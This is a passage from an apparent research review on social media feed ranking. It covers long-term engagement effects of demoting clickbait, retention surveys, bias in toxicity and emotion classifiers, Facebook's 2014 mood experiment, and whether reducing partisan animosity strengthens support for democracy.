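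*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that changes rarely look good in a short test and then turn out badly, or the reverse. Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests and found that 95 per cent would have led to the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft once looked for an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

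But the participants named changes to content quality as one of three exceptions, alongside some pricing experiments and games that push players too hard to spend money. This makes the YouTube and Facebook results only somewhat more credible, because Sigerson and colleagues take both cases from the earlier survey, so they are not new evidence. The participants also thought that the public literature exaggerates how common reversals are, because they make better stories. A platform that demoted clickbait and simply lost some watch time would have had little reason to publicise it.

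The Netflix figure is based on a comparison of two weeks with two months, so it would miss a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared somewhere between one month and two years.

### How long a test has to last

People usually react to a post at once, but they take longer to decide how often to open an app. Workshop participants reported that a change to social media ranking can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, a one-week test would detect about 15 per cent of the eventual effect, a two-week test 28 per cent and a three-month test 88 per cent.

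Demoting low-quality content can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Suppose a platform demotes clickbait, and people immediately spend 0.5 per cent less time per visit but eventually visit 1 per cent more often. Total time is down by about 0.2 per cent after two weeks, breaks even after a month and is up by nearly 0.4 per cent after three months. A team that decided after two weeks would have cancelled a successful change. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles YouTube's.

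Pinterest has measured a similar delay for posts that are new to the platform. Its ranker has little data on such posts, so showing them is risky. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a long-term holdout in which some users got no fresh posts. Pinterest removed the same number of random posts from everyone else's feeds, so that both groups had the same amount of content available. Showing fresh posts reduced engagement in the short term, but the gain in retention outweighed the loss. Fresh posts are not necessarily better posts, but the experiment is further evidence that a feed can give up some immediate engagement and keep more users.

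Platforms can also make better use of the engagement they already record. Cunningham and colleagues report broad agreement that actions which take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or following its author, predict retention better than casual ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) likewise found in usage data that saving posts and exploring a topic in depth predicted that users would return, while skimming many posts was often a misleading signal. After visits of more than 20 minutes, people came back about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones.

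That study is observational, so the pattern may partly reflect that people with more free time both stay longer and return sooner. It also doesn't rule out the problem in the potato-chip model, since a feed that is hard to stop scrolling could produce long visits too. Because long, angry replies also take effort, putting more weight on effort would reduce clickbait more reliably than it would reduce political fights.

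### Asking people whether they would come back

A platform could try to predict retention by surveying users. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that several platforms had found surveys about individual items whose predicted answers correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this. Most of the platforms at their workshop used such surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, describes the practice as "far from pervasive" in the industry.

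*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all of whom work at Meta, provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers asked users of an unnamed social media platform, directly after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The five possible answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The team collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

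They first tested whether the answers helped predict if a user would return the next day. A model based on the user's past behaviour was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the user's answer raised this to 83 per cent. Answers to two more familiar questions, whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.

Five percentage points is a surprisingly large gain from one answer about one video. The question mentions returning to the platform, so some people may have reported their general habits instead of judging the video. Data from the previous 28 days would capture much of those habits, but not a recent change in how someone feels about the app.

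Most users never see the survey, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict how any user would answer about any video. It uses the platform's existing engagement predictions, details of the video, the user's history and signs of negative feedback. The ranker then adjusts each video's score as follows:

- If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
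- If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty, which grows as the chance falls.
- In between, the score stays the same.

The table shows some results of a 14-day experiment with this ranking, in the paper's units and with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Videos skipped | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
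| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a count such as sessions per user. Read as a percentage, the new ranking's effect was three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true figure could be almost zero. The fall in reported content is much clearer.

The experiment is good evidence that a platform can show fewer videos that people object to without losing engagement in the first two weeks. Unlike YouTube, Meta did not have to wait for engagement to recover. This may be because the survey question selects for posts that bring people back, and such posts are often pleasant to watch at the time.

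It is weaker evidence about quality in general, because reports and "not interested" taps measure whether viewers object to a video, and a falsehood that delights its audience would draw few of either. Bakhshi and colleagues also acknowledge that a two-week follow-up cannot establish longer-run value for users. The effect on sessions could build to about 0.1 per cent over months, or it could fade as creators learn what the new model rewards.

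### When the ranker learns the wrong lesson

A platform's attempt to help its users can also have the opposite effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign against late-night scrolling on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

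Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the ranker had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Its data did not capture the reminders' message about going to sleep, so when these people watched the reminders, the ranker counted the views as interest in celebrities and recommended more celebrity videos.

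These effects are surprisingly large for a single video of under thirty seconds, given that fewer than one in five people in the treatment group received a reminder. The experiment tested a well-being campaign rather than a quality ranking, but its lesson for quality ranking is that a platform's system keeps learning from what users do with the posts it promotes. If a platform promotes civil political posts and some users reply with insults, an engagement model could learn that these users enjoy political arguments. Experiments with browser extensions mostly miss such effects because the platform does not detect the changes the extensions make.

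A platform can reduce this risk by excluding responses to promoted posts from the ranker's training data or giving them less weight. But it would lose useful information, since some people may discover that they like the promoted posts.

### Clickbait, accuracy, civility and bridging

The evidence for a long-term gain concerns mostly clickbait and other low-grade content. Other kinds of quality may work differently, even if they cost the same amount of engagement at first. Cunningham gives a formula that explains why. Suppose we want to predict how much a post contributes to a user's returning, from its predicted engagement and its quality. With everything measured in standard deviations, the best weight on quality is

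(*b* − *ac*)/(1 − *c*²)

Here *a* is the correlation between engagement and retention, *b* between quality and retention, and *c* between quality and engagement. The values in the table are invented, and *a* is set to 0.5.

| Kind of quality | Correlation with engagement (*c*) | Correlation with retention (*b*) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of clickbait | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.27 |
| Civility | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.16 |

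Promoting civil posts would reduce engagement today by as much as promoting posts without clickbait. But a platform that wanted people to come back should promote posts without clickbait and demote civil ones. Nobody can observe *b* for single posts, so a platform has to infer it from long experiments, separately for each kind of quality.

Clickbait is the easiest case because users notice when an article doesn't match its headline, and after enough disappointments they open the app less. YouTube's and Facebook's results both fit this explanation.

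Accuracy is harder, since readers often never learn that a story was false. Cunningham compares ranking factual claims by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone. Honest publishers are limited to true headlines, while dishonest ones can use whatever attracts the most clicks, so the most clickable headlines will be false more often than average. Readers may become more sceptical in general without being able to tell which stories to doubt. And if a false story confirms what readers already believe about the other party, they may never be disappointed by it.

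Surveys give a platform only limited help with accuracy. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Yet Cunningham, who has worked with such data, writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time. Both can be true if users' answers are a poor guide to accuracy but a better one than their comments and shares. A platform that cares about accuracy will probably also need fact-checks or source ratings, and cannot count on higher retention to cover their cost.

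Civility matters most for affective polarisation, but improving it is more likely to reduce retention than improving other aspects of quality. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from "sensitive" content, which includes abuse, hate speech and very partisan politics. In his experience, demoting low-quality content tends to improve retention, but demoting sensitive content often reduces it. He estimates that sensitive content usually changes retention by around 0.1 per cent or less, so the loss is small, but he does not describe it as temporary. This evidence is mostly an insider's summary of unpublished tests. The public experiments have mixed results. Hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook in one, while the trials on Nextdoor found no change.

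Users' stated preferences also do not show whether better content would reduce engagement. The Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues wanted fewer of the political tweets that the ranking algorithm chose for them, but people can dislike an argument and still return to follow it. No published experiment on demoting hostile posts has run long enough to show whether people eventually return more often, as they did on YouTube.

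There is some reason to expect bridging to sacrifice less engagement, because it rewards one kind of engagement instead of working against engagement altogether. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which attracted a politically diverse audience were much higher in quality than those which attracted only one side, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Some smaller platforms have built feeds around similar ideas. The Knight-Georgetown Institute mentions the video site Dailymotion, which began recommending videos with differing opinions on topics a user likes, and Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by people who have disagreed before.

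The effect of bridging on retention is still unknown. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found that their altered feeds slightly reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X, but those feeds differed a lot from one another and ran for only a few months. A large platform could measure the effect much better by adding a bridging term to its ranking and withholding it from a random group of users for two years, as Facebook did with its penalties for clickbait.

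## What can go wrong when a feed selects for emotion or empathy?

A feed that promotes compassion or demotes anger can favour some groups over others, hide justified complaints and give its owner a way to steer people's moods. Researchers have observed some of these problems. Classifiers wrongly flag harmless posts by some groups more often than those by others, and experiments have both improved and worsened users' moods. There is also evidence that empathy can make people more partisan, but it comes from surveys and invented news stories, not from feeds. Creators might also fake empathy to gain reach, and a company or government might use the same controls to inflame people, but these two dangers are hypothetical so far.

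### Empathy for one's own side

Compassion for a victim easily turns into anger at whoever seems responsible. *Moved by Social Justice*, a paper on collective action for racial equality, explains that injustice makes people angry when it affects them or someone they feel concern for. A compassionate post about a family that lost its health insurance may leave readers furious with the party that voted to cut coverage.

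In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) argue that empathy often increases polarisation in American politics. In May 2016, they surveyed 1,000 people, measuring their empathic concern (the tendency to feel sympathy or compassion for someone in distress) and asking them to rate both parties on a seven-point scale. The more empathic people were, the more they favoured their own party and the less they liked the other one.

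According to their model, going from the lowest possible empathy score to the highest raises the probability of giving the other party the worst rating by 0.27. Hardly anyone is at either extreme, so this figure overstates the link for most people. An increase of one standard deviation in empathic concern multiplies the odds of a lower rating by about 1.3. Although more empathic people rated the other party lower, they were less upset by the idea of a relative marrying someone from that party or a neighbour putting up its campaign sign.

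Simas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,232 students at the University of Houston. Everyone read about a campus protest that forced organisers to cancel a speech, and in which a protester hit a bystander who wanted to hear the speaker. Depending on the version, the protesters were either the College Democrats, opposing a speaker known for attacking Democrats, or the College Republicans, opposing one known for attacking Republicans.

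Students with little empathic concern treated a speaker who attacked their own party about the same as one who attacked the other party. Students one standard deviation above average in empathic concern were more willing to silence the speaker who attacked their own party (3.77 versus 3.22, on a scale the paper describes as seven-point in one place and five-point in another). They were also more likely to find some amusement in the bystander's injury if he had come to hear an opponent (a probability of 0.68 versus 0.54).

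However, the same results show that empathy extended to opponents. More empathic students were less amused by the bystander's injury whichever speaker he had come to hear, though the reduction was smaller when the speaker was an opponent. They also felt more sympathy for him and less desire to punish the protesters, and neither effect differed significantly between the two versions of the story. The experiment randomised the story but not the students' empathy, so it doesn't show that making people more compassionate, for example by changing their feeds, would make them more partisan.

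A Dutch replication supports only part of the argument. Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, surveyed 1,258 voters and again found that empathic concern went with more polarisation, but that perspective-taking, the habit of working out how things look to someone else, went with less. In their version of the protest experiment, with 438 students, bias in whom people wanted to silence did not increase significantly with empathic concern, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size. Bias fell as perspective-taking rose, and the students who scored highest on perspective-taking showed none. The sample was too small to test the result about amusement.

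Simas and colleagues found little evidence that perspective-taking helps. Gillissen and colleagues point out that the American estimate for dislike of the other party was in the same direction and becomes significant with a simpler statistical model. Both teams measured perspective-taking as a trait, so their results don't establish that it reduces hostility. People who already dislike their opponents less may find it easier to imagine their point of view.

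*Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* (Casey, Vanman and Barlow, 2023) also found that people feel less empathy for political opponents than for allies or people with no stated politics. The study gave 4,737 people in the United States and Britain stories about someone suffering. The gap in empathy was larger among liberals, partly because they judged their opponents more harshly on moral grounds. A feed that showed liberals and conservatives equally sympathetic stories about their opponents might therefore affect the two groups differently.

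Evidence also suggests that cross-party empathy helps when people make the effort. *Belief in the Utility of Cross-Partisan Empathy Reduces Partisan Animosity* reports four studies with 4,748 participants. In one experiment, participants who read that such empathy is useful reported less animosity and more desire for cooperation than those who read the opposite (Stanford University, 2022). Some of that difference could come from the second group becoming more hostile. The researchers also found that people who believed in the value of empathy wrote messages that opponents found more persuasive. *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans’ support for democracy* (Santos, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) reports a related benefit from four further studies.

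For a recommender, it matters whom the compassion in a post is for, but Perspective's compassion attribute doesn't account for this. A Democrat's post about a friend hurt by a Republican policy can score as highly as one about a flooded Republican town. A platform could give a bonus only to posts that show understanding of people on the other side, but it would have to guess the politics of both the author and the people in the post, and it would sometimes guess wrong. It could instead give more weight to curiosity than to compassion.

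Nobody has shown that promoting compassion in a feed increases hostility. The two feeds that promoted compassion in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed no sign of increasing hostility, though Stray and colleagues found no significant gain in empathy either.

### When anger is justified

A score that demotes outrage usually can't distinguish justified outrage from unjustified outrage. Someone who describes being refused a flat because of her race may sound as angry as someone who lies about a rival politician.

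Social movements often depend on anger at injustice, which may move people to act on a wrong they have known about for years. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of psychological research, calls anger the "prototypical protest emotion" and cites evidence that it helped mobilise farmers in the Netherlands and Spain. *Cancel culture can be collectively validating for groups experiencing harm* found that women who felt more anger and contempt had stronger intentions to take collective action. It also argues that public call-outs can give people who have been harmed a sense that others recognise the harm. A survey about feelings towards the other party could easily miss that benefit.

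Critics reply that online outrage often replaces action, because someone who has posted an angry message may feel they have done their part. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that people's compassion for victims and urge to punish wrongdoers evolved in small groups, where they were useful, and that feeds now exploit both.

Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) tested these claims most directly in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*. They collected nearly 1.3 million X posts that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. They used software to score the posts for outrage and three other qualities, then compared the scores with the posts' likes and reposts and the petitions' signatures. The table shows the approximate difference associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each quality.

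| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | 0% |
| Prosocial words, such as "generous" | +1% | +2% | +16% |
| Calls to act | −1% | −3% | +12% |
| Words of shared identity, such as "we" | +1% | +3% | +10% |

The four results for signatures suggest that demoting outrage might do petitions little harm, especially if warmer appeals replaced it in the feed. But more outrage was associated with more reposts, and petitions whose posts spread further got more signatures. When Leach and colleagues compared petitions whose posts had spread equally far, more outrage was associated with fewer signatures.

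That last comparison can mislead for the same reason as comparing only posts that a ranker has already selected. A petition that spreads widely without outrage probably has some other strength, such as a popular cause, which also attracts signatures. Outrage could then look harmful even if it had no effect on a reader's decision to sign. People also find petitions in many places besides X, and signing is only one form of action, and a fairly easy one. The study is good evidence that reach is a poor measure of how much an angry post achieves, but weak evidence that movements would do as well without anger.

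*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* examined real posts from a social network for neighbourhoods and found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users disproportionately flagged them too, so handing the decision to people would not solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment, merely witnessing this suppression had a negative effect on Black Americans.

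That study looked at flags for removal. A ranker that used the same scores could cause harm that is harder to notice, because users know when a platform deletes their posts but may never learn that it ranked them lower. The published results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge don't show whose posts lost views in the feed that demoted moral outrage.

Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. A platform can move towards that by demoting contempt for a whole group instead of anger in general. A woman's account of a racist landlord may express no hostility to Republicans or Democrats, so a feed that demotes partisan animosity might not demote her post. The distinction is harder to draw when she blames a party for abolishing the law that protected her. A classifier would have to separate an accusation against people in power from hatred of everyone who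 voted for them, and angry people often express both in the same sentence.

### Whose posts the classifiers misjudge

Even a platform with a fair definition of hostility needs software to apply it, and that software makes more mistakes about some people than others. In 2019, researchers testing for dialect bias found that, in one set of tweets, a classifier wrongly labelled 46 per cent of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in general American English. In a second set, the figures were 26 and 5 per cent (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers find racial bias built into hate speech detection*, 2019).

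Part of the cause was the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. Another team found the same racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Later work found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly would also reproduce this bias.

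Words for identities cause a similar error. If a word such as "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as abuse. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *Flagged for being queer* reports that moderation algorithms often rate posts by non-binary users as more toxic even when the posts are harmless.

Newer language models still have this problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested how well models recognise emotions in African American Vernacular English. Compared with general American English, the best models more often detected anger and disgust that weren't there, and less often detected joy that wasn't there. Two of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also missed real joy 3.5 to 4 times as often. A feed that used such a model to promote warm posts could therefore disadvantage Black users even if it demoted nothing.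 The "Diverse Approval" feed used GPT-4o-mini to rate posts, though that was a different task and might not have the same error.

A similar bias affects reward models, which score a language model's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on the African American Language texts, and frequently scored them lower than the mainstream ones. If a platform uses a language model to judge which posts are "valuable" or "constructive", its ratings may partly reflect how formal the English is.

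A small bias in scoring can have a large effect on a feed because users see only the top of the ranking. Suppose a platform shows the warmest 5 per cent of posts, warmth scores follow a bell curve, and the classifier scores one dialect 0.3 SD too low. Only about 2.6 per cent of posts in that dialect would be shown. People who write in that dialect would lose almost half their reach even though their posts were just as warm as everyone else's. These figures are hypothetical, and the dialect studies tested classifiers rather than live feeds ranked by emotion, so how much reach people would lose in practice is unknown.

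A platform that replaces Perspective with another classifier could also change which groups it protects, even if its rules stay the same. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that the disagreements were especially large for certain demographic groups.

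Some of these errors can be fixed. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* found that training a model to account for dialect made it fairer on texts rich in dialect without causing major errors elsewhere. A platform can also write the same message in two dialects, or swap one identity for another, and check whether the score changes. These tests are easy to run, but they cover only the groups that someone thinks to include. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either. Non-binary users often get fewer likes and followers, according to the USC institute, so a feed that ranks by popularity may already show their posts less. The new feed's errors are therefore best compared with the old feed's, separately for each group.

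### Staged compassion and bland posts

Once a feed promotes compassionate posts, people who want reach can stage compassion or use it to disguise an attack. They could film themselves handing money to a homeless man, or have a chatbot rewrite an attack several times until one version scores well for compassion.

Suppose a feed ranks posts by the average of four scores from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

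| Post | Compassion | Curiosity | Reasoning | Personal story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack on the other party | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| The same attack with a sad anecdote and a question | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Dry but fair account of the dispute | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The attack goes from last place to first without becoming any fairer. Subtracting half of each post's toxicity score wouldn't necessarily change the ranking. If the rewritten attack had a toxicity of 0.3 and the fair account had none, the attack would still score higher, at 0.35 to 0.30. The anecdote might even make the attack more effective, since it gives readers a victim to care about and a party to blame.

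Other authors may avoid contentious topics. A local newspaper that loses readers whenever it covers a bitter planning dispute could cover charity runs and school concerts instead. The platform's scores would improve, and perhaps its thermometer ratings too, but people would know less about a decision that affects them.

Research cited by Stray and colleagues has observed creators responding to ranking, and X's labels for reply bait suggest that some people write such posts. The incentive to stage compassion could also be strong. In the petition study by Leach and colleagues, prosocial words were barely associated with more likes or reposts. If warmth wins little reach by itself, most of the reward for it would come from the score.

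No published study has found creators gaming an empathy score, but the field experiments were too small to give creators a reason to try. It is therefore unknown whether staged compassion would be a nuisance, like reply bait, or would make the score useless.

Insincere compassion is not always harmful to readers. A politician who expresses concern for the other party's voters only to gain reach still shows his followers that such concern is acceptable. This could matter because partisans seem to misjudge their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes a study in which people felt more empathy for opponents than they expected fellow partisans to feel. In related experiments, correcting people's exaggerated ideas of how much their own side hates the other reduced affective polarisation and support for violence. Faked concern for opponents might have a similar effect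 if readers believed it, though faked concern for one's own side would not.

A platform could make its empathy score harder to game by relying on ratings from people with different politics, who might recognise an attack disguised as sympathy. It would still need to watch for organised groups posing as the other side. Giving the score a small weight would also reduce the reward for faking empathy, but it would reduce any benefit from the score too.

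### Steering moods

In June 2014 the journal *PNAS* published a paper by Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock on an experiment that Facebook had run on its users' emotions. A month later, in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) wrote that the company's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

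Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer posts with negative words. Each time someone opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Because positive words appeared in 46.8 per cent of posts and negative words in 22.4 per cent, each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

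| Feed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

All four changes were statistically significant but tiny. The largest was a drop of one positive word per thousand. Participants wrote an average of about 177 words each during the week, so a typical person would have taken more than five weeks to write one fewer positive word. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

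Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still matter on a network as large as Facebook, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This is a fair point about totals, but it does not mean that any individual's mood changed noticeably. Counting words also does not measure mood very well, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, and software that looks for single words can count "not happy" as happiness.

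People also wrote less overall when their feeds contained less emotion. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. A platform therefore has a commercial reason not to make its feed too bland, especially by showing fewer positive posts.

The lack of consent caused more concern than the size of the effect. Users had agreed to Facebook's general data policy when they signed up, which Kramer and colleagues treated as informed consent. Cornell, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics rules for research on people did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma acknowledged that the federal rules did not bind a private company either. *PNAS* required its authors to follow those rules, but the editors therefore considered it appropriate to publish the paper. Whether users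 should have to agree to emotional ranking outside research is a separate question of principle.

The 2024 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, whose participants had volunteered, is better evidence that a feed can change how people feel. Adding hostile posts made people angrier and colder towards the other party, though the effects were small and brief.

A feed that promotes bridging posts can easily be changed to promote divisive ones. In the earlier example with three posts, a bridging weight of +0.3 put the fair account of a local dispute first. With a weight of −0.3, the attack on the other party would score 0.70, the holiday photo 0.20 and the fair account 0.01. A company under pressure from a government could apply the change only to one party's supporters, or only in the week before an election. It could also do harm by calming people, for example by demoting angry posts about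 a corruption scandal the government wanted forgotten.

Well-intentioned changes to a feed can also make people feel worse. In one of the experiments by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression, and people using the feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a slightly worse experience on average.

Engagement ranking already affects users' moods, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, even if nobody intended it to. This is the best reply to the fear that a feed selecting for emotion would manipulate people. A platform that measures emotional effects can at least notice and correct them, though anyone who wanted to inflame people could use the same records.

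Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of detecting a crude reversal of the bridging weight. They could score the posts in volunteers' feeds and look for a sudden rise in hostility, which needs far fewer volunteers than detecting a change of one or two degrees in their feelings. A small change aimed at a few thousand undecided voters would be much harder to find, because hardly any of them would be among the volunteers.

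## Should a platform try to change how partisans feel, and who should decide?

A platform has good reason to check whether its ranking makes partisans more hostile, and to change the ranking if it does. The case for deliberately trying to make partisans feel warmer towards each other is weaker, partly because experiments that reduced Americans' dislike of the other party have mostly failed to strengthen their support for democracy. It is also unclear who should decide. Companies have commercial interests, most users never change their settings, and a government that could order a platform to make people friendlier could use the same power to make them more obedient.

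### Does less dislike make democracy safer?

The main reason for thinking that affective polarisation endangers democracy is that people who see the other party as a menace may be willing to bend the rules to keep it out of power. In some surveys, people who dislike their opponents more do hold less democratic views. But a politician who calls the other side traitors could make his followers both more hostile and more willing to bend the rules, even if neither attitude affected the other. To test whether hostility weakens support for democracy, researchers have to change people's feelings and see whether their views on democracy change too.

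Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, did this in five surveys with about 12,000 Americans. In four of them, participants played a game in which the first player receives some money and can send part of it to the second. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants always played second, and the researchers led them to believe that the first player supported the other party. The first player sent some participants a large share of the money in all three rounds and sent the others nothing.

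Participants whom the opponent trusted felt much warmer towards the other party and were less uncomfortable about dealing with its supporters. But they were no more attached to democratic norms, and no less tolerant of partisan violence, than participants who received nothing. They also didn't judge their own member of Congress differently after learning how he or she had voted. The surveys measured only immediate reactions, and the game warmed feelings more effectively than it cooled them, so the results don't show that decades of rising hostility are harmless.

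*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in three experiments with 8,385 people. Some participants thought about a friend from the other party, some learned what their opponents really believed about policy, and some watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain. Dislike fell by roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100, at least as much as in most experiments with re-ranked feeds. The interventions did not significantly reduce support for an antidemocratic candidate, for redrawing districts to suppress the other party's votes, or for political violence.

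*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger test with more complicated results. The researchers collected 252 ideas from academics and practitioners, chose 25 and tested them in a survey of 32,059 Americans. The table shows the results on scales from 0 to 100.

| Attitude | Average in the control group | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction |
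|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 |

The treatments that most reduced animosity were showing people sympathetic opponents and reminding them of a shared identity. Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents' views and warning them that democracy could collapse did most to reduce support for undemocratic practices. A platform that mainly wants to protect democracy might therefore do better to promote evidence that the other side respects elections more than people assume than to promote kindness.

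However, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates. This makes sense, because a voter who disapproves of closing polling stations may still vote for the politician who closes them if she hates the other party. Some treatments may have changed both attitudes separately, so the pattern doesn't prove that one change caused the other. But voting for undemocratic candidates to keep out a hated party is the most plausible way for dislike to damage a democracy.

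Even if that link is real, researchers would struggle to detect the benefit of a better feed. Suppose that support for undemocratic candidates falls by 3 points for every 10-point fall in animosity. A feed that reduced animosity by 1.5 points would then reduce this support by 0.45 points, or about 0.019 SD. Without a baseline survey, an experiment would need two groups of about 43,000 people each to detect that, roughly nine times the whole sample of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

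Americans' attitudes may also be unusually fixed. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 study of nine democracies. Some participants read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, then listed at least three similarities. The university reports that people became 3 to 10 points warmer towards their opponents, less willing to discriminate against them and more supportive of democratic principles, but it presents the United States as the exception. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarisation is dangerous.

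The detailed results were mixed across countries. The exercise did not measurably change feelings in France, Spain or Brazil. In Italy, people became warmer towards their opponents but also more aggressive and less supportive of democratic norms. The benefits came mainly from Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden. Listing things in common with opponents might also directly remind people that those opponents deserve a vote. If so, a feed that warmed their feelings in some other way might not have the same benefit.

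A platform can make a better case for reducing hostility by pointing to the benefits in everyday life. People who feel warmer towards the other side tend to be more comfortable having its supporters as friends or neighbours, which is worth something even if it has no effect on elections. But a company that says its feed protects democracy needs separate evidence.

### Treating unequal sides as equal

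Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, object to the goal itself. They complain that technology policy has ended up "solving for solidarity, not equality", and argue that research on polarisation usually measures the distance between groups and ignores which group has more power. When people with less power demand equality, those above them often react with hostility. The civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked such a backlash, so someone who looked only at the thermometer gap would count both movements as harmful.

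CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, contrasts Black Lives Matter, which called for greater equality, with Stop the Steal, whose activists tried to overturn an election. Both movements could widen the thermometer gap (the difference between how warmly partisans rate their own party and the other party) by the same amount.

The objection is especially strong against feeds that promote civility. A classifier for reasoning and respect would rank a calm, well-argued proposal to take the vote away from some citizens above a furious reply from one of them. The proposal also wouldn't count as AAPA content if support for an undemocratic practice were the only AAPA factor it expressed.

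Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarisation becomes dangerous when groups stop seeing each other as legitimate or stop trusting each other to hold fair elections, but they want platforms to serve democracy, including equality, instead of simply reducing polarisation. Somebody would then have to decide which movements advance equality. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* points out that mass movements all claim to fight for justice, and argues that platforms are neither equipped nor entitled to judge who is right. A platform's owner might, for example, sincerely believe that Stop the Steal was defending democracy.

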